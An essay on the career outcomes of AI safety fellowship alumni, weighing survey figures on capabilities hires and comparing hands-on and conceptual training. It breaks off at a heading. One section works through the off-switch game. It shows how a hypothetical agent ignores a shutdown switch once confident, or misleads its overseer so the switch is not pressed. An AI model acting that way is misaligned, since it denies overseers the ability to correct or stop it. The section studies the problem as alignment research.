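In early to mid 2024, MATS asked the alumni of its first four programmes, which ran between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023, about their careers since. Of these alumni, 72 replied, a response rate of 46%. Among those who replied, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, 29% were doing alignment research independently, and one person (1.4%) was working or interning on AI capabilities.

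MATS first put the capabilities figure at 7%, then published a correction. Five alumni had chosen the capabilities category. Two were outside the report's scope because they had not completed the programme before the winter of 2023–24, and another two first answered in September 2024, too late for the statistics. Counting the two late respondents would give 3 out of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS argued, fairly, that this would mislead because several other alumni had also answered late. Still, excluding four people cut the figure by a factor of five.

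MATS quoted the job descriptions of the three alumni within scope. One was on the "Pretraining team at Anthropic", and another did "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic". The third worked at an incubator on startups meant to boost AI safety, and many people would not call that capabilities work.

At least two MATS alumni had gone on to work on pretraining, even though fellowships give little practice at that scale. MATS did not say what they had done before the fellowship, so they may already have had the necessary experience.

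A reader asked whether people on the labs' safety teams counted as working on alignment. MATS replied that they had generally chosen alignment as their category, and that some had also chosen capabilities. It said it was checking where every alumnus had ended up and would share the results separately.

### Later figures

In a discussion of its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS said that 3.7% of surveyed alumni were working on capabilities. It gave no count, but 3.7% could be two people out of 54 or three out of 81, so this may have been an early tally from the same survey. MATS said one alumnus had joined a capabilities team at a frontier lab and then moved to safety projects as soon as possible.

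The largest outside dataset covers 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes, including MATS, Pivotal and several AI governance fellowships. Its compiler estimated that 4.5% of them, around 30 people, worked at frontier labs but not on the explicit safety teams. The compiler used AI tools to extract the data and judged who worked in AI safety without a formal definition. The compiler called the results a rough guide and offered the raw data to people who could explain how they would use it.

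This 4.5% may overstate the share of technical fellows who do capabilities work, because it includes anyone at a lab who isn't on a safety team, such as a lawyer or a product engineer. It may also understate that share, because only 218 of the 647 profiles came from MATS, and the dataset includes governance fellows and journalists, who rarely become machine-learning engineers. If all 30 people counted in the 4.5% had come from MATS, they would make up 14% of its fellows in the dataset.

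The most recent figure comes from the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), an essay by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving. One participant used the 2024 survey to argue that MATS sends about three people into capabilities for every 100 it sends into safety jobs. But someone writing for MATS cited its longitudinal career data, in which the ratio of alumni in safety roles to those in capabilities roles is 8 to 1, or 12.5 in capabilities for every 100 in safety.

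The comment included no counts, dates or definitions, and MATS does not seem to have published the data behind it. The data may come from the search for every alumnus that MATS described in 2024. The ratio is more believable than an equally undocumented figure that made MATS look better would be, because MATS had a strong incentive to let the older survey stand.

The ratio also fits another MATS claim, made in its adverts for autumn 2026, that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working directly in AI safety or security. If both figures describe the same people, about 10% work in capabilities and the remaining 10% do something else.

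| Figure | People covered | Who classified the jobs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% in capabilities | 72 alumni of MATS's first four programmes, 2024 | The alumni | More than half did not reply |
| 3.7% in capabilities | Surveyed MATS alumni, 2024 | The alumni | No count |
| 4.5% at frontier labs outside explicit safety teams | 647 people from nine fellowships | The compiler, with AI tools | Mixes capabilities with other jobs, and technical fellows with governance fellows |
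| 8 safety roles to 1 capabilities role | MATS alumni, 2026 | Not stated | No counts or definitions |

### How much the missing replies could matter

If 72 replies were 46% of the alumni, there were about 157 alumni in all, and about 85 did not answer. The share of all alumni in capabilities is then

0.46 × 1.4% + 0.54 × q

where q is the share among the people who did not reply. Nobody knows q, but it is easy to see how much depends on it.

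| Share of non-respondents in capabilities (q) | Share of all alumni in capabilities |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 3% |
| 10% | 6% |
| 20% | 11% |

If everyone who didn't reply worked in capabilities, the figure would be 55%. That is implausibly high, but the survey alone can't rule it out.

There are reasons to think q is higher than 1.4%. Someone who had left for a pretraining team might be reluctant to tell an AI safety programme about it, and people who have lost touch with the field have less reason to answer its surveys. But many of the missing alumni may have been safety researchers who were busy.

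The survey could even be consistent with a ratio of 8 to 1. If half of the 85 alumni who did not reply were working on safety, compared with 78% of those who did, about 63% of all alumni would be in safety. A ratio of 8 to 1 would then require about 8% to be in capabilities, including eleven of the 85. The real explanation could be different, since the newer ratio may well cover later programmes too, but neither figure has to be wrong.

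A later MATS survey, a voluntary one that 123 alumni answered in the third quarter of 2025, has a similar problem. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, part of MATS's 2026 selection analysis, warns that those who replied were disproportionately engaged and successful. It also puts between 50% and 100% of each cohort at frontier labs. Those figures look like an error in categorising the answers, since nearly all the same people also appear as employees of AI safety organisations, and they are too doubtful to use as evidence of how many alumni join the labs.

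### Job labels and time

Surveys that let alumni classify themselves depend on what each person thinks "capabilities" means. An engineer who trains Claude to follow instructions better could honestly choose safety, capabilities, or both. Job titles are also ambiguous, because a "member of technical staff" could be a safety researcher or someone who makes pretraining faster. The 4.5% estimate avoids these problems by counting everyone outside a named safety team, but it therefore includes people who have nothing to do with capabilities.

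Independent researchers, who made up 29% of respondents in 2024, also make the results harder to interpret. There were 56 people in safety and one in capabilities if independent researchers count as working on safety, or 35 and one if they don't. They may also be the group most likely to change jobs, since many live on short grants. One respondent had applied for safety jobs for years and found working on short-term grants too stressful to try again.

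Timing also affects the result. The 647 profiles include people who were still on a fellowship and could not yet have moved on to a job. About 11% of people in the dataset went on to another fellowship, which keeps them in AI safety for a few more months but doesn't show whether they will find a job there. MATS has changed its own wording in a way that partly addresses this. Its summer 2026 advert, published after 446 fellows had gone through the programme, said that about 80% of alumni worked in AI safety or security, and did not limit the claim to earlier graduates. The autumn advert covers only people who finished before 2025, who have all had well over a year to find work.

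The capabilities share could also rise over time. Alumni who take a safety job at a frontier lab can move to a capabilities team without changing employer, and an old survey won't record the move. They can also move in the other direction, as the alumnus who left a capabilities team did.

### Placements from other programmes

More than 35% of fellows in Anthropic's past cohorts joined the company to work full-time on AI safety, according to its call for applicants for January 2027. Anthropic says it has helped many others find full-time safety work elsewhere. It gives no figure for fellows who took capabilities or product jobs, at Anthropic or elsewhere, and their share can't be worked out from the 35%. The fellowship now has capabilities tracks, so a single hiring rate for all fellows would also be less informative than before.

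LASR Labs says in an advert that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. The advert doesn't explain how LASR Labs counted, how many alumni it failed to trace or whether those it counted still do that work. The 90% could include someone who spent six months at a safety organisation and then joined a product team.

ARENA published a full breakdown for its eighth course, but the survey took place on the last day.

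| Situation at the end of ARENA 8.0 | People |
|---|---|
| Confirmed full-time AI safety job, starting within four months | 6 |
| In a hiring process for an AI safety role | 6 |
| Applying for AI safety roles | 8 |
| Planning to apply | 5 |
| Not planning to work directly on AI safety | 1 |

The one person in the last row wanted to work on the overlap between AI safety and biosecurity, so nobody reported leaving for a capabilities job. The six confirmed jobs all predate the course. ARENA deserves more credit for two of the six hiring processes, which came about because the participants were at the course and in its shared office. For the other participants, the table shows what they hoped to do after five weeks among safety researchers. Whether they succeed depends partly on how many safety jobs there are.

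### The ARENA prediction that nobody seems to have checked

In 2023, after McDougall and O'Rourke published their report on ARENA's second course, a critic asked whether the course might be training people for capabilities work. McDougall answered that the course chose people who already knew about alignment. The median participant put their chance of a career in technical AI safety at over 70%, although McDougall admitted such answers are not always reliable.

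The critic thought ARENA was picking suitable people but still had two worries. The first was that AI safety jobs are fewer, lower paid and less stable than capabilities jobs, so a graduate with the right skills might apply for a capabilities job while wishing for a different one. The second was that what people do in the first year after a course is a poor guide to what they will do in the second or third.

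McDougall replied that all five full-time participants in the first ARENA course had gone on to work that excited McDougall, including interpretability, a MATS place and independent alignment research. Courses like ARENA also give people friends and motivation in AI safety, which makes them more likely to stay. McDougall would change position if a check a year later found a "nontrivial fraction" of ARENA's early participants working in capabilities, but this did not seem "at all likely".

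More than three years later, ARENA does not seem to have published such a check. Its latest impact report uses surveys from the beginning and end of the course, and ARENA is not among the nine programmes in the 647-person dataset. The check would not take long, since the dataset's compiler went through hundreds of profiles in a summer. Around the start of 2024, the organisers of an introductory AI safety course did something similar for 342 former participants and found 123 working more or less full-time on AI safety, up from 18 when they joined. A check on ARENA would also have to record what alumni outside AI safety were doing and set a numerical threshold for "nontrivial".

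The closest evidence comes from MATS, and it gives some support to the critic's first worry. From April to July 2024, 36 fellows stayed on for an extension after the main programme. About five months later, MATS reached 18 of them. Eleven were working full-time on AI safety, three had no job, and one had taken a technical role unrelated to safety at a frontier lab. Most of the fellows had hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of someone with that plan succeeding.

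Eighteen people are too few to estimate a rate from, and MATS didn't say why the one fellow took the job. But fellows evidently felt the pressure the critic described. At the end of the extension, most survey respondents worried about whether they had enough technical experience, and some mentioned that top labs asked for three to five years of engineering experience. A fellow might sensibly take an ordinary engineering job to get that experience and plan to return to safety work later.

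### Reasons for being hired besides skill

Alumni may get jobs because of what a programme taught them, because of who vouches for them, or because they were already good enough when they applied. MATS asked its alumni about the first two in its 2024 survey. Of the respondents, 54% had applied for a job since MATS and got past the first round. When asked how MATS had helped them in hiring, 49% said it had improved their research or technical skills, 38% said it had given them achievements that employers could easily recognise, and only 8% said it had not contributed.

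The 2025 survey asked a similar question and let people choose more than one answer.

| How MATS helped | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from a mentor | 21 |
| Individual support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Something else | 6 |

Skill was the most common single answer, but the CV, connections and references together got 75 mentions, so *Where do MATS alumni go?* concludes that networks and credentials mattered more. Neither interpretation is very reliable, because people find it hard to know why an employer chose them, and a paper written during the fellowship improves both a person's skill and their CV.

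In MATS's selection analysis, a reference from an AI safety organisation was the type of reference most strongly linked to admission. Such references were modestly linked to mentors' later ratings, but that link mostly disappeared after adjusting for other parts of the application. Since employers in the field also rely heavily on recommendations from people they know, a fellowship could help someone get a job even if it taught them little.

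Familiarity could also partly explain Anthropic's hiring rate. By the end of a fellowship, its researchers have watched a fellow work for four months, far longer than any interview. The MATS fellows in the 2024 extension were looking for jobs at labs where often nobody had seen them work. The two groups also differ in date, selection and the number of jobs available, so the gap between Anthropic's rate of over 35% and the MATS fellows' lack of clear successes doesn't measure how much familiarity helps.

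Some alumni thought MATS had slowed their technical development. One former machine-learning engineer told MATS that they would plausibly have improved more as an engineer by staying in that job, because it involved harder technical problems. Without the programme, another would probably have spent more time learning to code. For them, a fellowship might make a later capabilities job slightly harder to get, at least on technical grounds. The usual worry that fellowships prepare people for capabilities work assumes that fellows would not otherwise have improved their technical skills.

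Programmes also select people for what they want to do. In 2024, MATS said that mentors had rated the median fellow 8 out of 10 for commitment to reducing AI risk, and 85% of fellows at 6 or above. A score of 5 meant that a fellow might switch focus entirely if the work became too inconvenient. A critic replied that many of those mentors worked at or closely with frontier labs, so they were poor judges of whether fellows were too keen to join one.

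According to MATS, mentors at the labs gave their fellows an average of 7.3, compared with 8.0 from other mentors. Among fellows with a score of 5 or below, 63% had a mentor at a lab, compared with 27% of the rest. MATS thought that lab mentors were probably stricter judges and that their fellows were probably less committed on average. The critic found the second explanation much more likely. If so, the fellows with the best contacts at the labs are also the ones most likely to take whatever job a lab offers. Nobody has published a comparison of these ratings with where the fellows went.

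In 2023, Coefficient Giving surveyed 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and asked how they got there. Of these, 60% named a programme or organisation funded by its capacity-building team among their four biggest career influences, though only six people named MATS. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* acknowledges that some respondents came through those same organisations, and that a survey run by their funder may have prompted people to think of them. More fundamentally, the survey looked for people who had ended up working on these risks, so it could not show how many others had taken part in the same programmes and gone into something else.

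### What rejected applicants could show

Every figure in this section so far covers only alumni. Measuring a fellowship's effect on where people work also requires the rate among similar applicants who were turned away. Suppose a careful survey found that 10% of a fellowship's alumni worked in capabilities. The fellowship would have halved the rate if 20% of those applicants did so too, but more than doubled it if only 4% did.

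The closest thing to a comparison is what fellows think they would have done without the fellowship. In a MATS survey of its winter 2023–24 fellows, who could choose several answers, 24% said they might have done independent alignment research without a mentor, and 21% said they might have worked at a technology company outside alignment. So perhaps a fifth would have used their technical skills at a technology company anyway, though the answers don't show how many would have worked on AI.

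A better comparison is possible because good applicants often miss out. Kidd, writing before the 2024 survey came out, put MATS's acceptance rate at about 15% and described many rejected applicants as very proficient researchers or engineers. For summer 2026, MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 more applicants on a waiting list. Those who were never called from the list should be fairly similar to those who barely got in. A researcher could compare what members of each group were working on after one year and again after three.

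If the true rates of working in capabilities were 10% and 5%, one year's applicants, with 63 people in each group, would be too few to detect the difference. The 95% margin of error on the difference would be about nine percentage points. Five years of applicants would reduce it to about four, just small enough to detect the five-point gap.

Some rejected applicants also reapply and get in later. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, another part of the selection analysis, reports that 569 of roughly 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 had applied to MATS before. Others join a different fellowship, so part of the comparison group would get similar training. That would make MATS's effect look smaller than the effect of fellowships in general. The researcher would have to compare people by whether they got a place the first time, and record any training they did later.

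Even a clear result would combine the effects of skill, reputation and motivation. Separating these effects would require a third group, such as people who worked through ARENA's free exercises on their own. They would have much of the technical knowledge without a mentor's recommendation or a cohort of friends in AI safety. If they moved into capabilities jobs about as often as ARENA's graduates did, the skills, or the sort of person who wants them, would probably explain more of those moves than the programme's reputation. These people would be hard to find because nobody keeps a list of them.

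MATS has the application records needed for the main comparison, but it also has a stake in the result. Kidd has said that an independent analysis by a capable team would obviously be better than an internal one. An outside team could do the analysis if MATS shared the names of past applicants, which would require the applicants' consent or strong privacy protections.

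## Programmes built around conceptual research

A fellowship could avoid supplying capabilities teams with people skilled in fine-tuning by teaching other skills. A few programmes already train people mainly in conceptual research, meaning work on definitions, arguments, theory and new research agendas, largely without experiments on models. These programmes are small, and several of their organisers have written frankly about what went wrong.

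### What participants do

Dovetail is a research group in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have beliefs, goals and plans. Its advert for a ten-week fellowship describes the work as finding formal definitions of relevant concepts, proving theorems about them and communicating the results (Dovetail, 2026). The ideas often start out vague, so fellows first have to express them mathematically. The group reads papers together, meets two to five times a week and expects a write-up at the end. The work doesn't involve machine learning itself, though the theorems should apply to machine-learning systems.

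Dovetail thinks newcomers need about six weeks to learn enough agent foundations to see how the ideas relate to the research problems. In a ten-week fellowship, that leaves about four weeks for a fellow's own problem.

The closest equivalent to ARENA is the Iliad Intensive, a month-long course for people with a strong background in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. Iliad tells applicants to expect "more math and less coding" than at ARENA. Its April 2026 course in London took 16 of 40 applicants and covered 20 subjects, one a day. On the reinforcement learning day, students could either do ARENA's introductory exercises, which involve writing Python programs that learn to move around a small grid, or work through a sheet of mathematical problems, which involve proving that such methods eventually find the best policy. Iliad (2026) has published both versions. Another day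 covers machine-learning engineering, so students also get a little practice at training models.

Some programmes also have participants plan their own research. Iliad asks its autumn 2026 fellows to develop new research directions and a proposal, according to a listing on Effective Altruism's job board. PIBBSS (2025) hoped that participants in an earlier six-week residency with Iliad would later win philanthropic funding to start research groups or support other projects.

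### An exercise: when would an agent accept being switched off?

Safety researchers want AI systems that let people turn them off. A system with a goal may have a reason to resist, since it can't pursue the goal once it is off. A fellow might spend a few weeks trying to state exactly when an agent would let people turn it off, which is a simple form of a problem known as the off-switch game.

Suppose an agent is considering an action worth U to a human, where U is negative if the action would do harm. The agent doesn't know U but has probabilities for its possible values. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. Here, the agent "accepts being switched off" if it expects waiting to turn out at least as well as either alternative.

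The fellow then needs some assumptions. Assume that the agent wants U to be as high as possible, and that the human knows U and presses the switch exactly when U is negative. The agent's expected results are:

- acting at once: E[U]
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting: E[max(U, 0)]

max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, so its average is never less than the average of U or 0, and the agent always accepts. It strictly prefers to wait if it thinks the action could be either good or harmful. If it is certain that the action is good, waiting and acting are worth the same, and even a tiny penalty for waiting would make it act.

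Next, the fellow tries to break the result. Real people make mistakes, so suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. To keep the algebra short, let U be +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise. Acting is now worth 20p − 10, and waiting is worth 10p − 10e. Waiting is at least as good as acting when

e ≤ 1 − p

In words, the agent waits instead of acting only if it thinks the human is no more likely to be wrong than it is. With a human who is wrong 10% of the time, this gives:

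| Agent's confidence that the action is good (p) | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5 | Wait |
| 80% | 6 | 7 | Wait |
| 95% | 9 | 8.5 | Act |

The agent stops accepting oversight as it becomes more confident, and p is only the agent's own estimate. An overconfident agent would therefore ignore the switch when people most need it to work.

The assumption about the agent's goal matters even more. If the agent values the action at 10 whatever the human wants, acting is worth 10 and waiting is worth 10 times the chance that the human allows the action, so waiting is never better. The original proof therefore works only for an agent that already wants what the human wants, and getting an agent to want that is a large part of the alignment problem.

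The definition also has a loophole, because an agent that distrusts the human's judgement could leave the switch alone but describe the action misleadingly so that the human doesn't press the switch. The fellow would have to require that the human decides on accurate information, then define "accurate" mathematically. A proposal for further research could start with that problem, or with how to stop an agent from becoming more confident than its evidence justifies.

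The hard parts of this work are choosing the definition and noticing which assumption the result depends on. The algebra is simple, and the work doesn't need a GPU or a dataset.

### Refine

Refine, a programme Adam Shimi ran in 2022 at the AI safety company Conjecture, tried to train people to find their own research problems. It aimed to produce conceptual researchers whose agendas were radically different from existing ones. Shimi looked for resourceful people with unusual ways of thinking and took five. They mostly discussed two sets of ideas about alignment and research method, and got feedback on their own ideas.

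In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi scored the result as zero out of five. Two participants were pursuing their own research ideas, but these were fairly close to established approaches. One was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted more training before working on alignment. Together they had written about 25 posts for the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. All five said Refine had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done.

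Shimi blamed the recruitment, selection and teaching. Refine had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, so it was unlikely to attract a linguist or a sociologist. It needed people who wanted to start on conceptual research right away, could cope with the emotional and financial strain of working independently, had their own ideas, and could learn from mistakes. Each participant was weak in at least one of these areas. Shimi also thought Refine should have begun with a tour of existing research and exercises in finding holes in people's models of alignment.

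The verdict of zero out of five is harsh, because very few people in any field come up with a radically new agenda, let alone during one short programme. Most fellowships would count two people with research ideas of their own as a good result. But Shimi also came to doubt the programme's goal, because training researchers to find new directions leaves the hardest question, what would solve alignment, to the people being trained. Conjecture planned no second cohort, and Shimi went back to working on that question directly.

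### PIBBSS

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) started the same summer and recruited from a much wider range of fields. The organisation now calls itself Principles of Intelligence but has kept the old name for its fellowship. The fellowship pairs researchers who study intelligent behaviour in nature or society with mentors in AI alignment.

PIBBSS had 20 fellows and 14 mentors in 2022. About five fellows came from philosophy, and others from physics, neuroscience, biology and economics. They spent six weeks in a reading group on AI risk before starting a 12-week project. The organisers judged that six to ten fellows made interesting progress on promising research, and that the fellowship made a real difference to 12 people's involvement with the field.

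The organisers' main complaint was that too little of the progress reached other people during the fellowship. Academics have a career reason to save their ideas for a polished paper, even when a quick forum post would bring criticism sooner. The organisers also found that fellows who wanted to apply ideas from fields such as evolutionary biology to current AI systems needed to know more about machine learning than the programme managed to teach them. Fellows with little research experience struggled more and needed more structure.

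For the second cohort, of 18 fellows, the organisers recruited more experienced people, typically in the last years of a doctorate or just after one. They also required three written reports and ended the programme with a public symposium. PIBBSS's *Retrospective* (2024) reports better output from this cohort. One fellow proved theorems about when an agent would want to keep its own way of making decisions. Another, a law professor, wrote a paper on using liability law to reduce catastrophic risk from AI.

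PIBBSS started with philosophers and biologists, but its projects then moved closer to ordinary AI research. Its *Retrospective* on the 2024 cohort reports more work on present-day machine learning, and about half of the 12 projects it lists deal with language models. One fellow from biomedical research studied how often features in sparse autoencoders occur together. The programme had come to need some of the skills that ARENA teaches, and the organisers wanted to give more technical support for experiments afterwards. They also wanted to restore some of the balance between technical and theoretical work.

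According to PIBBSS (2026), more than 73 people have completed the fellowship, and alumni have taken positions at Anthropic, Google, Oxford, Harvard and the UK AI Security Institute. The earlier retrospective also lists OpenAI. PIBBSS doesn't say how many alumni took these positions or what the jobs were, so the list shows only that people can go from a programme like this to a frontier lab. Another cohort of about 20 was due to start in Cape Town in November 2026. Applicants submit a written application and develop a project during interviews.

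### MATS's theory track and Dovetail

MATS offers conceptual training inside a mostly empirical fellowship. Its theory track covers agent foundations, formal models of trust, theories of how neural networks work, and the welfare of AI systems. The track aims to make lasting conceptual progress on problems that experiments on today's models may not settle. MATS looks for people who can do hard formal work, preferably shown in their writing, and cares less about whether they studied mathematics, physics, philosophy or economics.

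The teaching depends on the mentor. Abram Demski, who studies when one reasoning system could justifiably trust another, offers each fellow a one-hour individual meeting each week and a two-hour group meeting. He estimates an applicant's suitability as roughly philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill, so someone who scores 5 out of 10 on both ranks above someone who scores 9 and 2. A fellow may prove theorems that don't matter if they lack philosophical skill, or be unable to prove any if they lack mathematical skill. Fellows with the Alignment Research Center work in its office and spend about a quarter of their time collaborating or learning about others' research.

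MATS expects a paper, report or formal result by the end of the ten weeks, but also expects many theory fellows to need longer. It gives no separate figures for how many people take the track or what they do next. The success stories on its website include two alumni of earlier conceptual projects. Johannes Treutlein co-wrote a paper on strategies for using predictive models safely, started a doctorate, and has worked on testing alignment at Anthropic since 2024. Thomas Larsen went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for agent foundations, then founded an AI policy organisation and later joined a forecasting group. MATS chose these examples to advertise the programme, so they don't show what alumni typically do.

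The first fellowship at Dovetail, which began in late 2024, is better documented. Its founder received 14 applications, interviewed four people and accepted three, who joined a fourth from an earlier project. Dovetail paid the fellows $25 an hour and had spent about $24,000 on their pay by mid-February 2025, which comes to about 960 hours, or six full-time weeks each. Dovetail now thinks people need about that long to get up to speed.

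In that time they produced four explanations of existing research, two posts with small original results and two opinion pieces, but no papers. The founder thought that agent foundations research usually takes more than three months to produce anything worth publishing, whereas a fellow who trains a small model can often write a coherent paper even if the results are disappointing. The founder also accepted some of the blame for letting all four fellows choose their own topics, which meant that they collaborated less and that their supervisor couldn't keep up with the technical details of every project. The founder extended the fellowship by four months.

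Dovetail has since won a grant from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It planned a group of about four to six people, plus its two leaders, for summer 2026. It now pays £30 an hour. Shortlisted applicants get £200 to spend six to ten hours on a research proposal, which tests whether they can turn an interest into a problem they could work on.

### Do these skills carry over less?

Conceptual training is poor preparation for a lab job, judging by the requirements in Anthropic's adverts. Dovetail's fellows don't train models or build large software systems, so the programme would cover none of the five requirements for Anthropic's reinforcement learning fellowship, even fewer than ARENA would. Iliad includes a day of machine-learning engineering, which might partly cover one.

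That affects how soon a graduate could start such a job more than whether anyone would employ them. A capabilities team also needs people who can do mathematics, write clearly and recognise a promising question. A mathematician could learn the basics of model training from ARENA's free materials, but an engineer with no mathematics beyond school would probably need much longer to reach the level Dovetail expects.

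Even the off-switch exercise has a commercial use. Suppose a phone company's AI assistant is 95% sure that a customer should get a refund, and that paying gains the company $10 if the refund is right and loses it $10 if it is wrong. Staff who check such requests decide wrongly 1% of the time. By the same algebra, a check is worth 10 × (0.05 − 0.01) = $0.40. If it costs $1 in staff time, the company should let the assistant pay without a check. Product engineers make many decisions like this, and one who had done the exercise would know to ask where the 95% came from.

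Much of this ability predates the programmes, though, so the skills that carry over best may be the ones the courses did least to develop. Dovetail requires people to arrive ready for graduate-level mathematics, and Iliad picks its students for mathematical strength. The courses add knowledge of agent foundations, which few employers outside safety research can use, and practice in making vague ideas precise and explaining them, which plenty of employers would value.

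AI progress could make conceptual skills more transferable. The organisers of AFFINE, a month-long alignment theory seminar for 30 people in 2026, argue that models are getting very good at well-specified problems in coding and mathematics. They expect progress in alignment to depend increasingly on people who can find the right questions. If they are right, the same could happen in capabilities research, where AI is also doing more of the coding. Labs might then compete for the people that conceptual programmes train.

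Conceptual work can also involve improving models. One mentor team in the MATS theory track wants AI to reason better about questions with no clear right answer, such as how to organise society. The team tries to pick abilities that companies' usual training won't improve much. A fellow who learned to train or test for good reasoning could still use that skill at a company.

The career evidence is too limited to show whether conceptual programmes send fewer people into capabilities. Refine had five participants and Dovetail's first fellowship had four. Even if 10% of people like Refine's participants eventually took capabilities jobs, a group of five would have a 59% chance of including none. PIBBSS is larger, but a list of employers doesn't show how many participants took capabilities jobs. None of these programmes randomly assigned people to conceptual or hands-on training. Applicants chose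 what they liked and were good at, and someone who preferred proving theorems to training models may have been unlikely to join a pretraining team anyway.

### The case for independent research

Few organisations hire people to create new agendas, so conceptual training often leads to independent work on grants, which many MATS alumni were already doing in 2024. The main attraction of independent work is the freedom to study questions that no employer would pay for. Labs have reason to prefer work that helps with their next model, and fellowships have reason to prefer work that produces a paper within months. The organisers of AFFINE argue that both kinds of organisation push newcomers to accept an existing framing of the problem, because that is the only predictable way to get results quickly. If the existing framings are wrong, someone has to be free to spend a year looking for a better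 one.

Richard Ngo, a mentor in the MATS theory track, worked on alignment at DeepMind and governance at OpenAI before becoming independent. MATS's *Richard Ngo* describes an attempt to develop intuitive ideas such as trust, identity and integrity into a basis for new sciences. A product team seems unlikely to fund that. Independent researchers also lack one route into capabilities work, because they have no employer who could move them to another team.

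Getting feedback is a serious problem in conceptual research, because a bad definition can look reasonable for years, whereas an engineer whose training run fails usually finds out within days. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment*, which explains the thinking behind Refine, warns that the Alignment Forum gives little feedback even to established researchers and almost none to newcomers. The main alternative is to ask other researchers, but a newcomer usually doesn't know any. Dovetail's founder had a grant, invitations to conferences and mostly positive comments from fellows, but after three years of research had no result and was still unsure how good a researcher they were.

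Organised programmes also struggle to supply this feedback. *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program* describes a five-week course that promised personal feedback to its first 300 applicants. The organiser planned to delegate the work, then found that nobody else on the team had the technical understanding, communication skills and time to do it. The course started two weeks late, and about 15 of the 298 people who signed up took part.

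AFFINE made up for a shortage of mentors by having participants teach one another, using an app that showed who could explain which topic. It also told participants that it wouldn't judge them on output. At first they didn't believe this and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. They later rated their likelihood of recommending the seminar at 9.1 out of 10 on average, and its effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6. Because there was no output to examine, these scores don't show whether participants made real progress during the month or just enjoyed the conversation.

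Teaching one another also helps with isolation, at least for a month. AFFINE's participants were still in touch with an average of about seven others a month later. Dovetail's fellows worked remotely, but they used a shared chat server a lot and organised their own meetings to read textbooks together. Someone working alone on a grant has to arrange this kind of contact themselves.

Funding is harder to arrange. Dovetail's first grant was $60,000, enough for 2,400 hours at $25 an hour, or a little over a year of full-time work for one person. A researcher who needs several years for a problem would have to keep persuading funders before having much to show them. This would again give the researcher an incentive to choose questions with quick, presentable answers, and so take away some of the freedom that independence was meant to provide.

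Longer funding would help. MATS (2026) has announced a residency that supports researchers for 6 to 24 months on ambitious agendas and lets them take calculated risks. So much freedom may best suit people who already have research experience. In 2023 PIBBSS let a handful of fellows work without a mentor and thought it went well, but it had chosen only people with evidence that they could work independently.

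## What a different curriculum would gain and cost

If a fellowship replaced its fine-tuning projects with conceptual research, fewer of its fellows would probably join capabilities teams. Fewer would probably get safety jobs too, so the change is worth making only if preventing those capabilities hires matters more than losing the safety hires.

### A simple comparison

Let S be the number of a programme's alumni in safety roles and C the number in capabilities roles. Let k be the harm done by one capabilities hire, measured in safety hires. If k = 2, it takes two extra safety researchers to make up for one extra capabilities researcher. Then

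net value = S − kC

Two hypothetical programmes cost the same and have 100 alumni each. The hands-on one has 80 alumni in safety and 10 in capabilities, the same 8 to 1 ratio that MATS reports. The conceptual one has 40 in safety and 2 in capabilities, and its other 58 alumni finish doctorates, teach or do something unrelated. If each alumnus in capabilities offsets the benefit of k alumni in safety, the programmes are equally good when 80 − 10k = 40 − 2k, which gives k = 5. The hands-on programme is better than the conceptual one if k is below 5 and worse if it is above 5.

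This comparison assumes that all safety alumni are equally valuable, but someone who starts a new line of research may be worth more than someone who runs experiments in an existing one. If each conceptual alumnus in safety is worth v ordinary safety hires, the programmes tie at k = 10 − 5v. With v = 2 they tie at k = 0, so the conceptual programme is better if capabilities hires do any harm.

| k | Hands-on | Conceptual, v = 1 | Conceptual, v = 2 |
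|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 79.9 | 40.0 | 80.0 |
| 0.1 | 79.0 | 39.8 | 79.8 |
| 1 | 70 | 38 | 78 |
| 5 | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| 10 | −20 | 20 | 60 |

Nobody has measured v, and it would be hard to measure because one exceptional person can raise the average so much. If 39 of 40 people are worth one ordinary hire each and the last is worth 41, the average is 2. A programme as small as Refine, which had five participants, could easily miss the one person who would justify the approach.

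### How much harm does one capabilities hire do?

In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (2023), MATS valued one more safety researcher at five to ten more capabilities researchers, which puts k between 0.1 and 0.2. It chose this range because it thought that most capabilities researchers work on things that hardly matter, such as image generation, and that safety has more easy problems left to solve. In 2026, the MATS commenter who reported the 8 to 1 ratio guessed that one new safety researcher may offset 100 new capabilities researchers, but said 10 would also be reasonable. Those figures put k at 0.01 or 0.1.

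On any of these figures, the hands-on programme's ten capabilities hires cancel out at most two safety hires. A conceptual programme could then compete only if v were close to 2, and the argument about capabilities would hardly affect the choice.

But both MATS estimates are for the median researcher. The alumni who joined Anthropic's pretraining team worked on language models rather than image generators, and a selective fellowship's alumni are probably better than the median in their next job. k also depends on how much safety hires achieve. In the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, one participant called most current alignment work useless and thought that people in the field do most good by helping others understand what is at stake. If a typical safety hire achieves a tenth of what MATS assumes, a k of 0.1 rises to 1, which is still well below 5.

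### The argument from the ratio of the two fields

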